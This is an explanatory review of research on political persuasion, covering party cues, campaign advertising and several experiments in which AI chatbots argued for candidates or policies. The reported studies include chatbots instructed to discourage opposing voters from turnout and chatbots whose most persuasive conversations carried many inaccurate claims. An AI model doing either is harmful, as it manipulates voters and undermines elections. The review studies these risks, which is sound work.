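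*Americans are more receptive to counter-partisan messages than previously thought* (MIT Sloan, 2023) gives the example of Trump voters who read a paragraph against waterboarding terrorism suspects. The paragraph cited a 2014 Senate report to argue that the technique rarely produced reliable intelligence. Some of these voters also learned that Trump supported waterboarding.

Learning their party leader's position moved people towards it, often by more than the message moved them the other way. But the message had about the same effect whether or not people knew that their leader disagreed. People seem to have weighed the leader's position and the argument as separate pieces of information. Rand and Tappin say in *Have we become too partisan to be swayed?* (MIT Initiative on the Digital Economy) that they had expected the opposite. Brailey and Kelly (2024) reanalyzed the data in *A Robustness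 Reproduction of Tappin, Berinsky and Rand (2023)* and got the same results.

This is strong evidence against the idea that a party cue stops people from using their own judgment, but weaker evidence that party identity makes no difference, because everyone in the study was a partisan. The study could not detect whether loyal voters have a lower w than independents on every issue, with or without a reminder of the leader's view. It also presented the leaders' positions without the supporting arguments that partisan media would normally provide.

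Comparisons between strong and weak partisans would help more, and one suggests that strong partisans are harder to persuade. PsyPost's *Elite rhetoric about Trump's prosecution had limited impact* describes a study of messages about the criminal cases against Trump. A prosecutor's message made people who leaned Republican slightly more opposed to retaliation, such as firing the prosecutor, but had no such effect on strong Republicans.

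### The message and the messenger

Afrouzi, Arteaga and Weisburst (2023), in *Is it the Message or the Messenger?*, tested how much a speaker's identity adds to an argument by playing recordings of speeches on immigration to more than 13,000 Democrats and Republicans around the 2020 presidential election. They took one passage favorable to immigrants and one unfavorable from real speeches by each president, Barack Obama and Donald Trump. Some participants heard the president's own voice, others heard an actor read the same words, and a control group heard nothing. Two more groups heard Obama or Trump pardon a Thanksgiving turkey, to test the effect of the voice alone, and this did not change their views on immigration.

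The presidents' speeches moved beliefs by about 2–8% in the direction of the message, and by more when the message went against the listener's party. In nearly every case, most of the effect came from the words. The president's identity added to the effect only when he broke with his party's line and the listener belonged to that party, as when Republicans heard Trump speak warmly of immigrants. In those cases, his identity accounted for 44–60% of the effect.

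The distrust explanation predicts that Republicans would discount Obama's words more when they heard them in his own voice, but the voice made no clear difference. This favors the explanation based on firm views, though participants who heard the actor knew they were listening to a presidential speech, so some may have guessed whose it was. The passages were also fairly conciliatory, and a speech that attacked the listener's party might have provoked more distrust.

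Distrust seems to matter more on unfamiliar subjects. *Partisanship overcomes framing in shaping solar geoengineering perceptions* examined opinions on cooling the planet by reflecting sunlight, which few people have thought much about. On a scale from 0 to 10, people trusted a messenger from their own party over a point more than one from the other party, and they supported the idea about 0.4 points more when the messenger from their own party described it. That 0.4-point difference equals 4 points out of 100, about as much as the AI conversations moved Trump voters towards Kamala Harris.

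*Endorsements vs. information* reports experiments with COVID-19 messages in which endorsements by partisan figures often made people less willing to get vaccinated. Trump's endorsement pushed different groups in opposite directions. Nonpartisan information often helped and rarely polarized people. Coppock likewise excludes cues about who supports a policy from the claim that persuasion happens in parallel. But Eunji Kim, another of the book's critics, says that most political messages now contain such cues. Unlike most of those messages, a chatbot can argue at length without an obvious party label, at least until someone warns voters that it may be biased.

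### What advertising and canvassing achieve

Persuasion looks far weaker in ordinary campaigning than in survey experiments. *The Minimal Persuasive Effects of Campaign Contact in General Elections* (Kalla and Broockman, 2017) combines 40 existing field experiments on American campaigns with nine new ones. In these experiments, campaigns contact some voters and leave similar ones alone, and researchers compare how the two groups vote or intend to vote.

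In the existing experiments, campaign contact within two months of a general election raised support for the candidate by 0.13 percentage points on average, with a margin of error that included zero. Kalla and Broockman's best guess is that this contact persuades 1 voter in 800, or 1 in 175 on the most optimistic reading of the data. Contact was far more effective in campaigns on ballot measures, where citizens vote directly on a policy and the ballot shows no party labels, with an average effect of 3.2 points. In primaries, where the candidates all belong to one party, the average was 4.5 points, but this estimate was so uncertain that the true effect could be zero.

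The nine new experiments help rule out other explanations. All of them studied the same canvassing organization, whose workers spoke to voters at their doors, so the voters did receive the message. The canvassers were also able to persuade voters in other elections. Before a 2015 Democratic primary for mayor of Philadelphia, they raised support for their candidate by about 11 points, but similar conversations in the last two months of the 2016 general election had no measurable effect on average. Rival advertising can't have canceled out the effect, because opponents didn't know which voters the canvassers had been assigned to persuade.

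The canvassers increased support for the Democratic candidate in Ohio's 2016 Senate race when they visited in late August and early September, but the gain was gone by election day. Visits closer to the election had no effect even in the short term. Kalla and Broockman think that by then voters have heard most of what they care to know, and that most of them decide by party label.

Campaigns did sometimes find people they could persuade. In one experiment that Kalla and Broockman include, a campaign surveyed voters to identify the persuadable ones, then sent them mail and gained 3.9 points. The method was limited because few voters answer such surveys. An AI campaign might overcome that limit by asking people about their views during the conversation.

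Later research on advertising found similar results. Coppock, Green and Porter (2022) tested online ads that appeared more than 1.1 million times and found only a small effect on the Democratic vote share.

### Do ads work differently on partisans?

*The small effects of political advertising are small* reports the largest test of who responds to advertising. Between March and November 2016, Coppock, Hill and Vavreck ran 59 experiments with 34,000 Americans, using 49 real ads from the presidential campaign. Participants watched one or two of these ads, or a car insurance ad for comparison, and then rated the candidates. The campaign ads changed the candidate's rating by 0.05 points on a five-point scale. They changed vote intention by 0.7 percentage points, which was too small to distinguish from zero.

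The researchers looked for groups or circumstances in which ads worked much better, and found none. Independents were no easier to move than partisans. Attack ads worked about as well as positive ones, and ads in closely fought states worked about as well as those in safe states. Ratings moved slightly more in the general election than in the primaries, the reverse of what the field experiments suggest, but this difference could be due to chance.

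These results rule out large effects in any part of the electorate, but not large relative differences between groups. Independents moved 0.02 points more than Republicans, with a margin of error of about 0.1 points. Since the average effect was only 0.05 points, independents could have moved three times as far as Republicans without the study detecting it. A threefold difference hardly matters for a television ad, but it would matter for a method of persuasion that moved people ten times as far.

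### Why issues move more than famous candidates

Party labels could explain the gap between ballot measures and general elections, but so could familiarity, since voters know far less about a proposed change to state law than about a presidential candidate. The New Republic's *Do Political Ads Even Work?* describes research on elections from 2000 to 2018 in which television ads had larger effects in lower-profile contests, such as House races, than in presidential ones. House and presidential candidates both have party labels, so familiarity must account for at least part of the difference.

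Canvassers in North Carolina also left leaflets about two other races in 2016. The leaflets moved voters by 0.18 standard deviations in a nonpartisan race for the state Supreme Court and by 0.07 in the partisan race for governor. One would expect this if party labels matter, but the difference is small enough to be chance, and voters probably knew less about the judges, which could also explain it.

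AI conversations also shift opinions on issues more than opinions of candidates. Vargiu and Nai note that chatbots moved opinion on a Massachusetts ballot measure to legalize psychedelic drugs by more than 10 points on a 100-point scale, compared with 2–3 points for the presidential candidates.

In the formula, voters have a small w for a famous candidate because their views rest on so much earlier information, and most have a larger w for an unfamiliar policy. NOMIS Foundation's *Policy over party* describes two large experiments in which Americans relied less on party cues after reading factual details of a policy. Conditions that demanded more mental effort did not reduce that reliance. People seem to follow their party partly because they know little about the policy, and a chatbot can quickly inform them.

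### Ceiling effects

Some apparent resistance to persuasion comes from how opinions are measured. Anyone who rates a candidate 98 out of 100 can't move up by more than 2 points, however good the argument. This is a ceiling effect, and a floor effect is the same problem at the bottom of the scale. After the attacks of September 11, 2001, approval of President George W. Bush rose from 30% to 81% among Democrats but only from 88% to 98% among Republicans. Republican approval rose by 10 of the 12 points it could have risen, so the smaller increase doesn't show that Republicans were less affected.

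The same shift in support changes a percentage less when it is near 0% or 100%. Statisticians often allow for this by using log-odds, ln(p / (1 − p)), where p is the probability that someone supports a candidate. If an argument adds 0.2 to everyone's log-odds, support rises from 50% to 55% in one group, from 95% to about 96% in another, and from 5% to about 6% in a third. The argument had the same underlying effect on each group, but the group at 50% appears to have moved about five times as far as the others.

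A polarized electorate has more people near the ends of the scale, so it will tend to look resistant in a survey even if its members are just as open to argument as people elsewhere. Their position still gives some protection against a campaign, since a voter whose chance of switching has risen from 5% to 6% will probably vote as before. But the protection may not last, because repeated arguments can push people who started far from the middle to the point where one more argument changes their vote.

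### Do polarized politicians strengthen party cues?

When parties take clear and opposite positions, voters can more easily tell which side they are supposed to be on. Druckman, Peterson and Slothuus (2013) gave Americans arguments for each side of an issue and described the parties as either far apart or close together on it. When the parties seemed far apart, participants followed their own party more, paid less attention to the quality of the arguments, and became more confident in the opinions they reached. This is a reason to expect AI persuasion on policy to work less well in a country with polarized parties, at least on the issues that divide them.

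Party cues can be powerful without much hostility between parties. Slothuus and Bisgaard (2021) surveyed the same Danes repeatedly around the time their party suddenly reversed its position on two major welfare issues. Its supporters changed their opinions quickly and substantially, even when the new position contradicted what they had believed. Denmark is among the less hostile countries on the affective polarization index, so the strength of party cues has to be measured separately from hostility.

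The Danish case and the immigration speeches both suggest that partisans are easiest to persuade when the message comes from their own party. A strong party identity could then make voters more vulnerable to an AI campaign that imitates their party's leader. A loyal supporter who hears a convincing fake recording of the leader announcing a new position has more reason to adopt it than an independent does.

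## Why did the same AI experiment move Canadians and Poles more than Americans?

The experiment probably moved Americans less because they already knew a great deal about Donald Trump and Kamala Harris, and few of them were undecided between the two. Differences in how the researchers ran the American experiment account for a smaller part of the gap. Polarization may have contributed, but it is unlikely to be the main cause, since voters in Poland dislike rival parties more than Americans do. These explanations are tentative because three countries are too few to show why countries differ.

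### How the experiment worked

*Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues* (Lin, Czarnek and colleagues, 2025) reports chatbot experiments with 2,306 Americans in late summer 2024, and with 1,530 Canadians and 2,118 Poles before their national elections in 2025. In Canada, the chatbots argued for either the Liberal leader, Mark Carney, or the Conservative leader, Pierre Poilievre. In Poland, they argued for either Rafał Trzaskowski of the centrist-liberal Civic Coalition or Karol Nawrocki, the candidate of the right-wing Law and Justice party.

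Before the conversation, participants rated the two candidates against each other on the 0–100 scale, rated their chance of voting from 0 to 100, and said whom they would choose if the election were held that day. Then they picked the policy issue that mattered most to them and wrote about why it mattered and how the candidates differed on it. Half of the Americans picked a personal quality instead, such as integrity or competence. The researchers randomly assigned everyone to a chatbot for one candidate or the other. After three rounds of messages, which took about eight minutes, participants answered the main questions again.

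Each chatbot received the participant's written answers, rating, intended vote and stated chance of voting. It was instructed to be positive, respectful and fact-based, to begin by acknowledging the participant's views, and to answer objections thoughtfully.

According to the study's own materials, the researchers told participants that the AI was neutral and that the purpose was to see how humans and AI interact. They revealed the chatbot's real instructions only at the end. Nature Asia's press release, *Artificial intelligence* (2025), says instead that participants knew the AI would try to persuade them. Warnings of bias make chatbots less persuasive, so voters who know that a campaign runs the chatbot might be persuaded less than these participants were.

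### How far people moved

The main result is the difference between people who talked to opposing chatbots, adjusted for their earlier answers. The Canadian and Polish figures in the table cover only the 766 Canadians and 523 Poles whose chatbots had the standard instructions. The other Canadians and Poles talked to chatbots with altered instructions.

| Gap between opposite chatbots | United States | Canada | Poland |
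|---|---|---|---|
| Candidate preference (points, 0–100 scale) | 2.9 | 10.0 | 9.9 |
| Would vote for Harris / Carney / Trzaskowski (percentage points) | 3.1 | 8.4 | 9.5 |
| Would vote for Trump / Poilievre / Nawrocki (percentage points) | 2.2 | 9.8 | 6.3 |

A gap of 10 points is roughly the sum of two chatbots' effects, since each moved the average person about 5 points towards its own candidate. In Canada, the pro-Carney chatbot moved people 4.6 points and the pro-Poilievre chatbot moved them 5.2. In Poland, each chatbot moved people 5.2 points.

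Voters who opposed the candidate the chatbot supported moved further than average. *AI chatbots can effectively sway voters* (Waldron, 2026) reports that these voters shifted by about 10 points in Canada and Poland. In the American conversations about policy, likely Trump voters moved 3.9 points towards Harris and likely Harris voters moved 1.5 points towards Trump.

The true gap is probably between 7.5 and 12.6 points in Canada and between 6.7 and 13.2 in Poland, so the two countries could differ by several points. Both ranges are well above the American one of 2.0 to 3.7.

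Poland elects its president in two rounds, so participants also said how they would vote in a runoff between Trzaskowski and Nawrocki. The effects were larger for the runoff, where the gap was 11.4 percentage points instead of 9.5 for Trzaskowski and 13.3 instead of 6.3 for Nawrocki.

### Turnout

The chatbots also tried to get their own candidate's supporters to vote, and Americans were not especially hard to move in this way. Trump supporters who talked to the pro-Trump chatbot put their chance of voting 2.2 points higher than those who talked to the pro-Harris one, and the equivalent gap among Harris supporters was 2.1 points. More than half of the participants had already put their chance at 100. Among the rest, the gaps were 4.0 points for Trump supporters and 5.2 for Harris supporters.

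In the American experiment only, the researchers also told each chatbot to discourage the other side's supporters from voting, but their stated chance of voting barely changed.

In Canada, neither chatbot clearly made its own candidate's supporters more likely to vote. In Poland, the pro-Trzaskowski chatbot raised the likelihood of voting by 4.4 points among Trzaskowski's supporters, but the pro-Nawrocki chatbot had no clear effect among Nawrocki's. So the threefold difference between countries is in which candidate people prefer, not whether they intend to vote.

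### What remained after 41 days

The researchers contacted the Americans again in October and early November, on average 41 days later, and 84% responded. They estimated how much of the effect lasted by comparing each person's change at that point with their change right after the conversation. For every point of immediate change, 0.34 points remained. If the effect had vanished in everyone who didn't respond, the figure would be a quarter of a point.

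This method is good at detecting weak effects, but it can also count changes that the chatbot didn't cause. Someone who spends eight minutes writing about abortion might settle on a firmer view and still hold it in October, whichever candidate the chatbot favored. Comparing the two groups directly at the follow-up avoids that problem. It gives a similar estimate, 26% of the original effect on candidate preference, but the estimate is so uncertain that the true effect could be zero. People who had talked to the pro-Harris chatbot were still 3 percentage points more likely to say they would vote for Harris, while no difference remained in stated votes for Trump.

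### Chatbots without facts

In Canada and Poland, the researchers told some of the chatbots not to use facts, evidence or reasoned argument. With these chatbots, the gap in candidate preference was 4.2 points instead of 10.0 in Canada, and 2.2 instead of 9.9 in Poland. They relied more on stories and metaphors, and one compared Carney to a ship's captain in rough water and then to a skilled gardener. In Poland, the pro-Nawrocki chatbot that was told not to use facts moved Nawrocki's own supporters 3.3 points towards Trzaskowski.

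Two other changes in Poland made no clear difference: instructing some chatbots not to tailor their arguments to the person, and giving others no advice on how to persuade.

The Canadian chatbots that didn't use facts were about as persuasive as the American ones that used facts to discuss policy. We would expect this if Americans had already heard most of the facts. The researchers didn't test chatbots without facts in the United States, so we can't tell how much of the small American effect depended on facts.

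### The Massachusetts ballot measure

Shortly before the November 2024 election, the researchers ran one more experiment with 501 people in Massachusetts, which was voting on whether to legalize and regulate psychedelic drugs. Participants rated their support from 0 to 100, and the researchers divided them into strong opponents (below 20), strong supporters (above 80) and everyone in between.

| Starting view | People | Comparison | Difference in support |
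|---|---|---|---|
| Strong opponents | 99 | Chatbot arguing for "yes" against a control chatbot | 14.8 points higher |
| In between | 193 | Chatbot arguing for "yes" against one arguing for "no" | 22.7 points higher |
| Strong supporters | 209 | Chatbot arguing for "no" against a control chatbot | 5.6 points lower |

Only the 22.7-point figure compares opposing chatbots, as the figures for the three countries do, but it leaves out the three-fifths of participants with strong views. It is fairer to compare people who initially opposed the chatbot's side. Strong opponents and strong supporters of the drug measure moved 14.8 and 5.6 points towards the other side, while likely Trump and Harris voters moved 3.9 and 1.5. The groups are small, so the size of each effect is uncertain, but Americans moved much further on the drug measure than on presidential candidates.

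Americans don't seem to resist AI persuasion in general. Something about the presidential race made them hard to persuade, and either party loyalty or familiarity with the candidates could explain it.

The effect spread to some related opinions. People with intermediate views ended up 8.9 points more favorable to legalizing drugs in general after talking to the "yes" chatbot than after talking to the "no" chatbot. Their views on cannabis, which was far more familiar and already legal in Massachusetts, hardly differed between the two groups. But the conversations were about psychedelics, so this is weak evidence that familiarity protects people from persuasion.

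### Could polarization explain the gap?

Besides Massachusetts, the evidence for polarization comes from the ratings people gave before and after the conversation. An American whose first rating was one standard deviation closer to Trump than average gave a second rating 40.9 points closer to Trump. The figures were 32.6 points in Canada and 31.7 in Poland. This suggests that Americans' preferences were more spread out to begin with, but the figure also rises when people repeat their first answer.

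Americans seem to have been somewhat more divided than Canadians and Poles, and also to have kept closer to their first answers. The regressions, which rely almost entirely on the first rating, account for 94% of the variation in Americans' second ratings and about 79% in the other two countries. These figures imply a standard deviation of roughly 43 points for the Americans' second ratings and 38 for the Canadians' and Poles', where the maximum possible is 50.

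The difference between countries isn't an artifact of the scale, because it grows slightly after adjusting for the wider spread. Dividing each gap by its standard deviation gives about 0.07 in the United States and 0.26 in both Canada and Poland. Ceiling effects don't explain the difference either, because opposed voters had plenty of room to move towards the other candidate.

The best evidence that polarization explains the difference between countries comes from people's feelings towards the parties. Participants rated how warmly they felt towards each side before and after the conversation. In the United States, which side the chatbot supported made no detectable difference to feelings towards Democrats or Republicans. In Canada, the pro-Carney chatbot left people 2.2 points warmer towards the Liberals than the pro-Poilievre one did, and the pro-Poilievre chatbot left them 3.9 points warmer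 towards the Conservatives. Canadians know their two main parties about as well as Americans know theirs, so unfamiliarity can't easily explain the difference. It seems more likely that Americans' feelings about parties are unusually fixed.

Poland is the main evidence against polarization as the explanation, since Polish voters were more hostile to each other than Americans were but moved over three times as far. Polish participants also felt 5.1 points warmer towards Trzaskowski's voters after talking to the pro-Trzaskowski chatbot than after talking to the pro-Nawrocki one, and the pro-Nawrocki chatbot had a similar effect on feelings towards Nawrocki's voters.

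A narrower version of the explanation may still hold, in which persuasion depends on how many people have a party they would never desert, rather than on how much they dislike the other side. Party identity is weak in much of Central and Eastern Europe, so if this is right, Poles would be hostile but persuadable, while Americans would be harder to persuade. The experiment can't test this, because the other explanations fit the same three results.

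### Famous candidates

The article's *Peer Review File*, which contains the referees' reports and the researchers' replies, shows that the researchers first suggested Americans had already heard so much about Trump, and to a lesser extent Harris, that a few more facts made little difference. A referee then asked them to say more about polarization and about two-party and multiparty elections. They added the number of parties and a flaw in their American instructions to their list of possible explanations, but not polarization.

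The fame explanation fits the candidates. Trump had been a presidential candidate or president for most of the nine years before the 2024 election. Carney, a former central banker, became Liberal leader only weeks before the Canadian election, and Nawrocki was a historian who had never held elected office. Poilievre and Trzaskowski were better known, but neither had attracted nearly as much attention as Trump.

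Familiarity could also explain the difference within the United States. Harris was less familiar than Trump, and the case for Harris moved Trump voters more than twice as far as the case for Trump moved Harris voters. Affective polarization wouldn't obviously predict this, since both groups heard arguments for the opposing candidate.

The earlier formula, in which a voter moves by a weight w times the distance to the message, can be used to estimate how much more Americans would need to have known. Suppose an opposed voter starts 90 points from the position the chatbot argues for. The American shift of 3.9 points then implies a w of about 0.04, and the Canadian and Polish shift of 10 points implies about 0.11. With the earlier example's five new facts per conversation, the American's old view would rest on about 110 facts and the Canadian's or Pole's on about 40. That difference is believable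 for a contest between a former president and a sitting vice president.

But years of loyalty to a party would produce the same results. To separate the two explanations, researchers would need to test a famous candidate whom people don't judge by party, or a little-known candidate whom people do judge that way.

### Differences between the experiments

Half of the American conversations were about the candidates' personal qualities. The regression results imply that these produced a gap of about 1.9 points, compared with 3.8 for conversations about policy. All the Canadian and Polish conversations were about policy, so 3.8 is the fairer figure to compare with their 10. The Canadian and Polish gap is then about 2.6 times the American one, down from about 3.4.

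The American chatbots had to win over opposed voters and also discourage them from voting, which may have made them less convincing. One pro-Trump chatbot told a participant who cared about the Supreme Court that it would make the case for Trump while also exploring why the participant's vote might not matter much. In Canada and Poland, the researchers dropped the instruction to discourage voting because they suspected that it had backfired. Nobody has measured how much it reduced the American effect, but the reduction could be considerable because the instruction applied only to opposed voters, who are the most open to persuasion.

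The researchers randomly varied the model in the later experiments, using GPT, DeepSeek and Llama in Canada, and GPT and DeepSeek in Poland. With GPT alone, the gap was 11.0 points in Canada and 7.6 in Poland. DeepSeek did better than GPT in Poland, but the difference could be due to chance. Using models from different companies therefore doesn't explain the smaller American effect, although the later experiments may have benefited from newer versions.

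**Time until the election.** The American experiment took place about two months before election day, and the Canadian and Polish ones were probably much closer to theirs. The researchers say they chose Canada and Poland after receiving the first referees' reports, one of which is dated April 17, 2025. Canada voted on April 28, and Poland held its first round on May 18. Campaign research finds that persuasion gets harder as a general election approaches, so timing should have made the Canadian and Polish effects smaller and, if anything, hidden part of the difference between the countries.

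The participants came from online panels, and none of the samples closely matched its electorate. About 13–20% of the Poles said after the conversation that they would vote for Nawrocki in the first round, but he won almost 30%. Dropouts can't explain much. About 6% of the Americans, 10% of the Canadians and 11% of the Poles left before finishing, and even if the chatbots would have had no effect on them, the Canadian and Polish gaps would fall only to about 9 points.

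The researchers also looked for the kinds of people who moved most, using a causal forest, a method that searches for combinations of traits that go with larger or smaller effects. They labeled this analysis exploratory because they hadn't planned it in advance. Trust in AI mattered most in Canada, where people who trusted it more moved further. Age mattered most in Poland, where older people moved less. Gender, education and race made no clear difference, and people who were more involved in politics moved less in all the experiments.

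These results give little reason to think that differences between the samples explain the gap. After the conversation, average trust in AI was about 53 out of 100 in the United States, 49 in Canada and 56 in Poland. Canadians trusted AI least but moved as far as anyone. Poles reported slightly more interest in politics than Americans did, so a lack of interest doesn't explain why they were easier to move.

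The analysis also included how warmly Canadians felt towards each party and how warmly Poles felt towards each candidate's voters. Neither was the strongest predictor. But the analysis covered only 766 Canadians and about 1,060 Poles, so the ranking of traits could easily change in a new sample.

### Voters who wanted neither candidate

The scale covered only two candidates, even in countries where many voters wanted someone else. Vargiu and Nai, who also refereed the article, objected that a rating of 50 could mean liking both candidates, disliking both or not caring, and asked whether forcing a choice between the two had exaggerated the effects. The researchers replied that stated vote choice, which included other options, had moved by similar amounts.

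That answers the worry about exaggeration well, but it doesn't settle the comparison between countries. The vote-choice results imply that after the conversation about 10% of Americans named neither Harris nor Trump. About 20% of Canadians chose neither Carney's party nor Poilievre's, and about half of Poles chose neither Trzaskowski nor Nawrocki for the first round. These groups include people who were undecided or didn't plan to vote.

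A Pole who supports a minor candidate may have no strong view on which of the two main candidates is better, and no party cue to settle it, so they can move a long way on the scale without abandoning their own candidate. The researchers classified people as supporters or opponents by which side of the scale they started on, so some of the "opposed voters" in Poland were committed to a third candidate.

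The runoff result supports this reading. The pro-Nawrocki chatbot had twice as much effect on the runoff vote as on the first-round vote, probably because voters on the right could keep their first choice in May and still agree to back Nawrocki in June. In one published conversation, a chatbot argues that Grzegorz Braun, a far-right candidate, may sound similar to Nawrocki but lacks the support to change anything.

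The study's ratings and vote choices are public, so someone could repeat the analysis using only people who named one of the two main candidates at the start. If the Canadian and Polish effects shrank towards the American one, the number of uncommitted voters would explain much of the difference. If they stayed near 10 points, the candidates' fame and voters' party loyalty would become more likely explanations.

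### Why three countries aren't enough

The experiment had a small effect in the United States and large effects in Canada and Poland. Anything that sets the United States apart from both countries fits these results equally well, including its two-party contest, its stable party system, its famous candidates and the researchers' different instructions. Recruiting more people in each country would make the estimates more precise but wouldn't help choose between these explanations.

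A trait that has nothing to do with persuasion can also fit the result by luck, because the United States will still rank highest of the three countries on it one time in three. Someone who checks ten unrelated traits should expect about three of them to "explain" the result. The researchers picked Canada and Poland because both had important elections coming up and members of the team knew those countries well, not because they represented different kinds of party system.

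To compare countries properly, researchers would need to run the same experiment in many of them, with the same instructions and models and at the same distance from election day. If the correlation between polarization and the size of the effect were 0.5, which is fairly strong, they would need about 30 countries to have an 80% chance of detecting it. They would need more to separate polarization from fame and party-system stability, because the three can occur together.

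Experiments within one country could answer much of the question more cheaply. Researchers could have Americans talk to a chatbot about an obscure candidate for state office and show the candidate's party label to only half of them. If party loyalty protects voters from persuasion, the label should make the chatbot much less persuasive. If knowledge protects them, the label should matter less, and reading a long briefing about the candidate beforehand should reduce the chatbot's effect.

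The 2028 presidential election offers another test, because the US Constitution bars Trump from being elected again. Americans will probably still be polarized, but the candidates may be less familiar. If a chatbot then moves opposed voters by 10 points, the candidates' fame will look like a better explanation than polarization for the smaller American effect in 2024. Researchers would have to repeat the Canadian or Polish experiment with the same model, since otherwise a larger American effect might only mean that chatbots had improved.

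## Within one country, which voters do AI conversations move most?

Voters who disagree with the chatbot's side move the most after AI conversations, partly because they have the most room to move. Nobody has yet shown that strong partisans resist chatbots better than weak ones, and the evidence on whether trust in AI matters is mixed. Telling voters beforehand that a chatbot is biased against their party makes it less persuasive.

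### The British experiments

In December 2025, *Science* published what was then the largest study of AI persuasion, by Hackenburg and colleagues. It included 42,357 British adults, counted as almost 77,000 participants because many joined more than one of the three experiments. They rated their agreement with statements on one of 707 political issues from 0 to 100 and explained their view in writing. Most then chatted with one of 19 AI models that argued for a set position, while a control group chatted about something harmless, such as cats or dogs. The persuasive conversations lasted nine minutes on average.

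Opinion moved 9.4 points towards the chatbot's position on average, and 15.2 points among people who had disagreed with it. To estimate what a campaign could achieve at best, the researchers used a statistical model to predict which combinations of AI model, instructions, training and personalization would persuade most, and picked the 500 conversations with the highest predictions. These moved opinion 15.9 points on average, and 26.1 points among people who had disagreed. The chatbots made 22.5 checkable claims per conversation in this group, compared with 5.6 on average, and 30% of the claims were inaccurate, compared with 16% on average.

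The 26.1 figure comes from only some of those 500 conversations, so it is much less certain than the averages. It also concerns policy issues, not famous candidates.

### Why opposed voters move furthest

If about half of the British participants began opposed, the other half must have moved only 3.6 points for the average to be 9.4. In the earlier formula, people with the same weight w move further the further they start from the chatbot's position, so the larger shift among opposed voters doesn't mean they are more open-minded.

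The table shows invented voters who talk to a chatbot arguing for a position at 100.

| Starting view | Movement if everyone has a w of 0.15 | Movement if w is 0.07 at the extremes |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 13.5 | 6.3 |
| 30 | 10.5 | 10.5 |
| 50 | 7.5 | 7.5 |
| 70 | 4.5 | 4.5 |
| 90 | 1.5 | 0.7 |

The last column shows the case where people with extreme views hold them more firmly, and there mild opponents move furthest. Extreme views can therefore make people move more or less, depending on how firmly they hold them. In the Massachusetts experiment, strong opponents moved much further than strong supporters, though both groups began about equally far from the chatbot's side. In that small sample, how extreme people's views were didn't predict how far they moved.

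The voters who move furthest often don't switch sides, so a campaign that wants votes would look for people just short of the midpoint, even though they add less to an experiment's average shift.

### Does it help to tailor the argument?

Hackenburg and colleagues tried three ways of tailoring the argument to each participant. They gave some models the participant's rating and written explanation. They trained others on conversations that included those details and the person's age, party, political knowledge, trust in AI and other traits. They also used a second model to choose, from at least a dozen drafts, the reply most likely to persuade that person. Tailoring added 0.43 points on average to an effect of 8.5 points, and no method added more than one point.

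This suggests that much the same arguments work on most people. If left-wing and right-wing voters responded to very different arguments, telling a chatbot which kind of voter it was talking to would make it much more persuasive. But some voters could still be far easier to move than others. If the same argument works best on two groups but moves one by 12 points and the other by 4, tailoring the argument to each group wouldn't help, even though the first group is three times as easy to persuade.

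The study's data could probably show whether such groups exist, because they include each person's party, political knowledge and trust in AI. But none of the 170 tables in the supplement gives the persuasion effect separately by any of these traits. Weighting the sample to match the British census on age, sex and education barely changed the results, so those three traits probably don't make an enormous difference.

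In a smaller American study in 2025, *Testing Theories of Political Persuasion Using AI*, Lisa Argyle and colleagues also found that tailoring added little. Arguments written by AI moved people away from their existing views, but a back-and-forth conversation was little more persuasive than a single message, contrary to the larger British study. The arguments had weaker and less consistent effects on people's tolerance of their political opponents, so a chatbot may bring people's policy views closer together without reducing affective polarization much.

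### Which side is easier to persuade?

Chen, Kalla and Le (2026), in *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models*, tested seven models released in 2025 on 19,145 Americans. The issues were whether to raise the federal minimum wage from $7.25 to $15 an hour and whether immigrants without legal status should qualify for the lower tuition that state colleges charge residents. In the first of two experiments, chatbots arguing for the tuition policy raised support by 20 percentage points, compared with 13.5 for a campaign video.

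In the second experiment, every chatbot argued against the participant's existing view. The table shows the effect in percentage points, averaged across the two issues, with answers converted to yes or no.

| Model | Arguing for the policy | Arguing against the policy |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 26.2 | 11.8 |
| GPT-5 | 20.9 | 11.9 |
| Gemini 3 | 20.7 | 9.5 |
| Grok 4 | 16.9 | 7.9 |

All four models were more persuasive when arguing for the policy, which is the Democratic position on both issues. Chen and colleagues suggest that chatbots may argue better for Democratic positions, or that people with conservative views may be easier to persuade. They also suggest that the conservatives who sign up for online surveys may be unusual, or that the pattern may be specific to these two issues.

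The published figures suggest that most of the difference comes from the tuition question. The researchers averaged the effects of arguing for and against each policy, and this average was five to nine times more uncertain for tuition than for the minimum wage, which happens when the two effects are far apart. The figures imply that Claude Sonnet 4.5 moved opinion by roughly 31 points when it argued for the tuition policy and 7 points when it argued against it. Its two minimum-wage effects must have been much closer together.

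If people with conservative views were generally easier to persuade, opponents of a higher minimum wage should also have moved much further than its supporters. The tuition result may instead reflect something about that issue, such as how many good arguments each side has or how much supporters care about it.

The researchers asked participants about their party and ideology, but their supplement lists no results by party. Results from other studies differ on which party's voters are easier to move. In the three-country study, likely Trump voters moved further than likely Harris voters. But in *Challenging Partisan Expectations Reduces Political Polarization* (2026), which measured how a conversation with an AI changed people's feelings towards partisan groups, Democrats revised their feelings more readily than Republicans did.

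### Why comparisons between groups are weak

*Challenging Partisan Expectations Reduces Political Polarization* found a statistically significant effect on Republicans for only one type of conversation. This is weaker evidence of a party difference than it sounds. For example, if a conversation moved Democrats by 4 points and Republicans by 2.5, each with a standard error (the typical size of chance error) of 1.5, only the effect on Democrats would be statistically significant. But the difference between the parties would be 1.5 points with a standard error of about 2.1, so they may have responded identically.

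A study just large enough to show that a chatbot persuades people is far too small to show whom it persuades most. If a study estimates the average effect with a standard error of 1 point, its estimate for each half of the sample has a standard error of 1.4, and the difference between the halves has a standard error of 2. Detecting a difference between two groups that is half as large as the average effect therefore takes 16 times as many people as detecting the average effect.

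Researchers also can't assign people to be strong partisans or to trust AI. If strong partisans tend to be older and follow the news more closely, researchers may mistake an effect of age or knowledge for an effect of partisanship. Randomization makes the people who talk to the chatbot comparable with those who don't, but it doesn't remove the differences between kinds of voters.

Given these problems, the best predictor is a voter's initial position, because its effect is large and appears in several studies. The next best is attention to politics. People who were more involved in politics moved less in all of Lin and colleagues' experiments, as Zaller's two-step model predicts when everyone receives the message. The evidence for party strength is much weaker. Researchers studying AI have rarely compared strong and weak partisans, and the best comparison so far concerns warnings about the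 chatbot.

### Warning people about the chatbot

The clearest evidence on warnings comes from *Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities*, by Matthew DiGiuseppe and Joshua Robison. Each participant in the study held a belief that most academic economists reject, for example that tax cuts pay for themselves, and ChatGPT argued for the economists' view.

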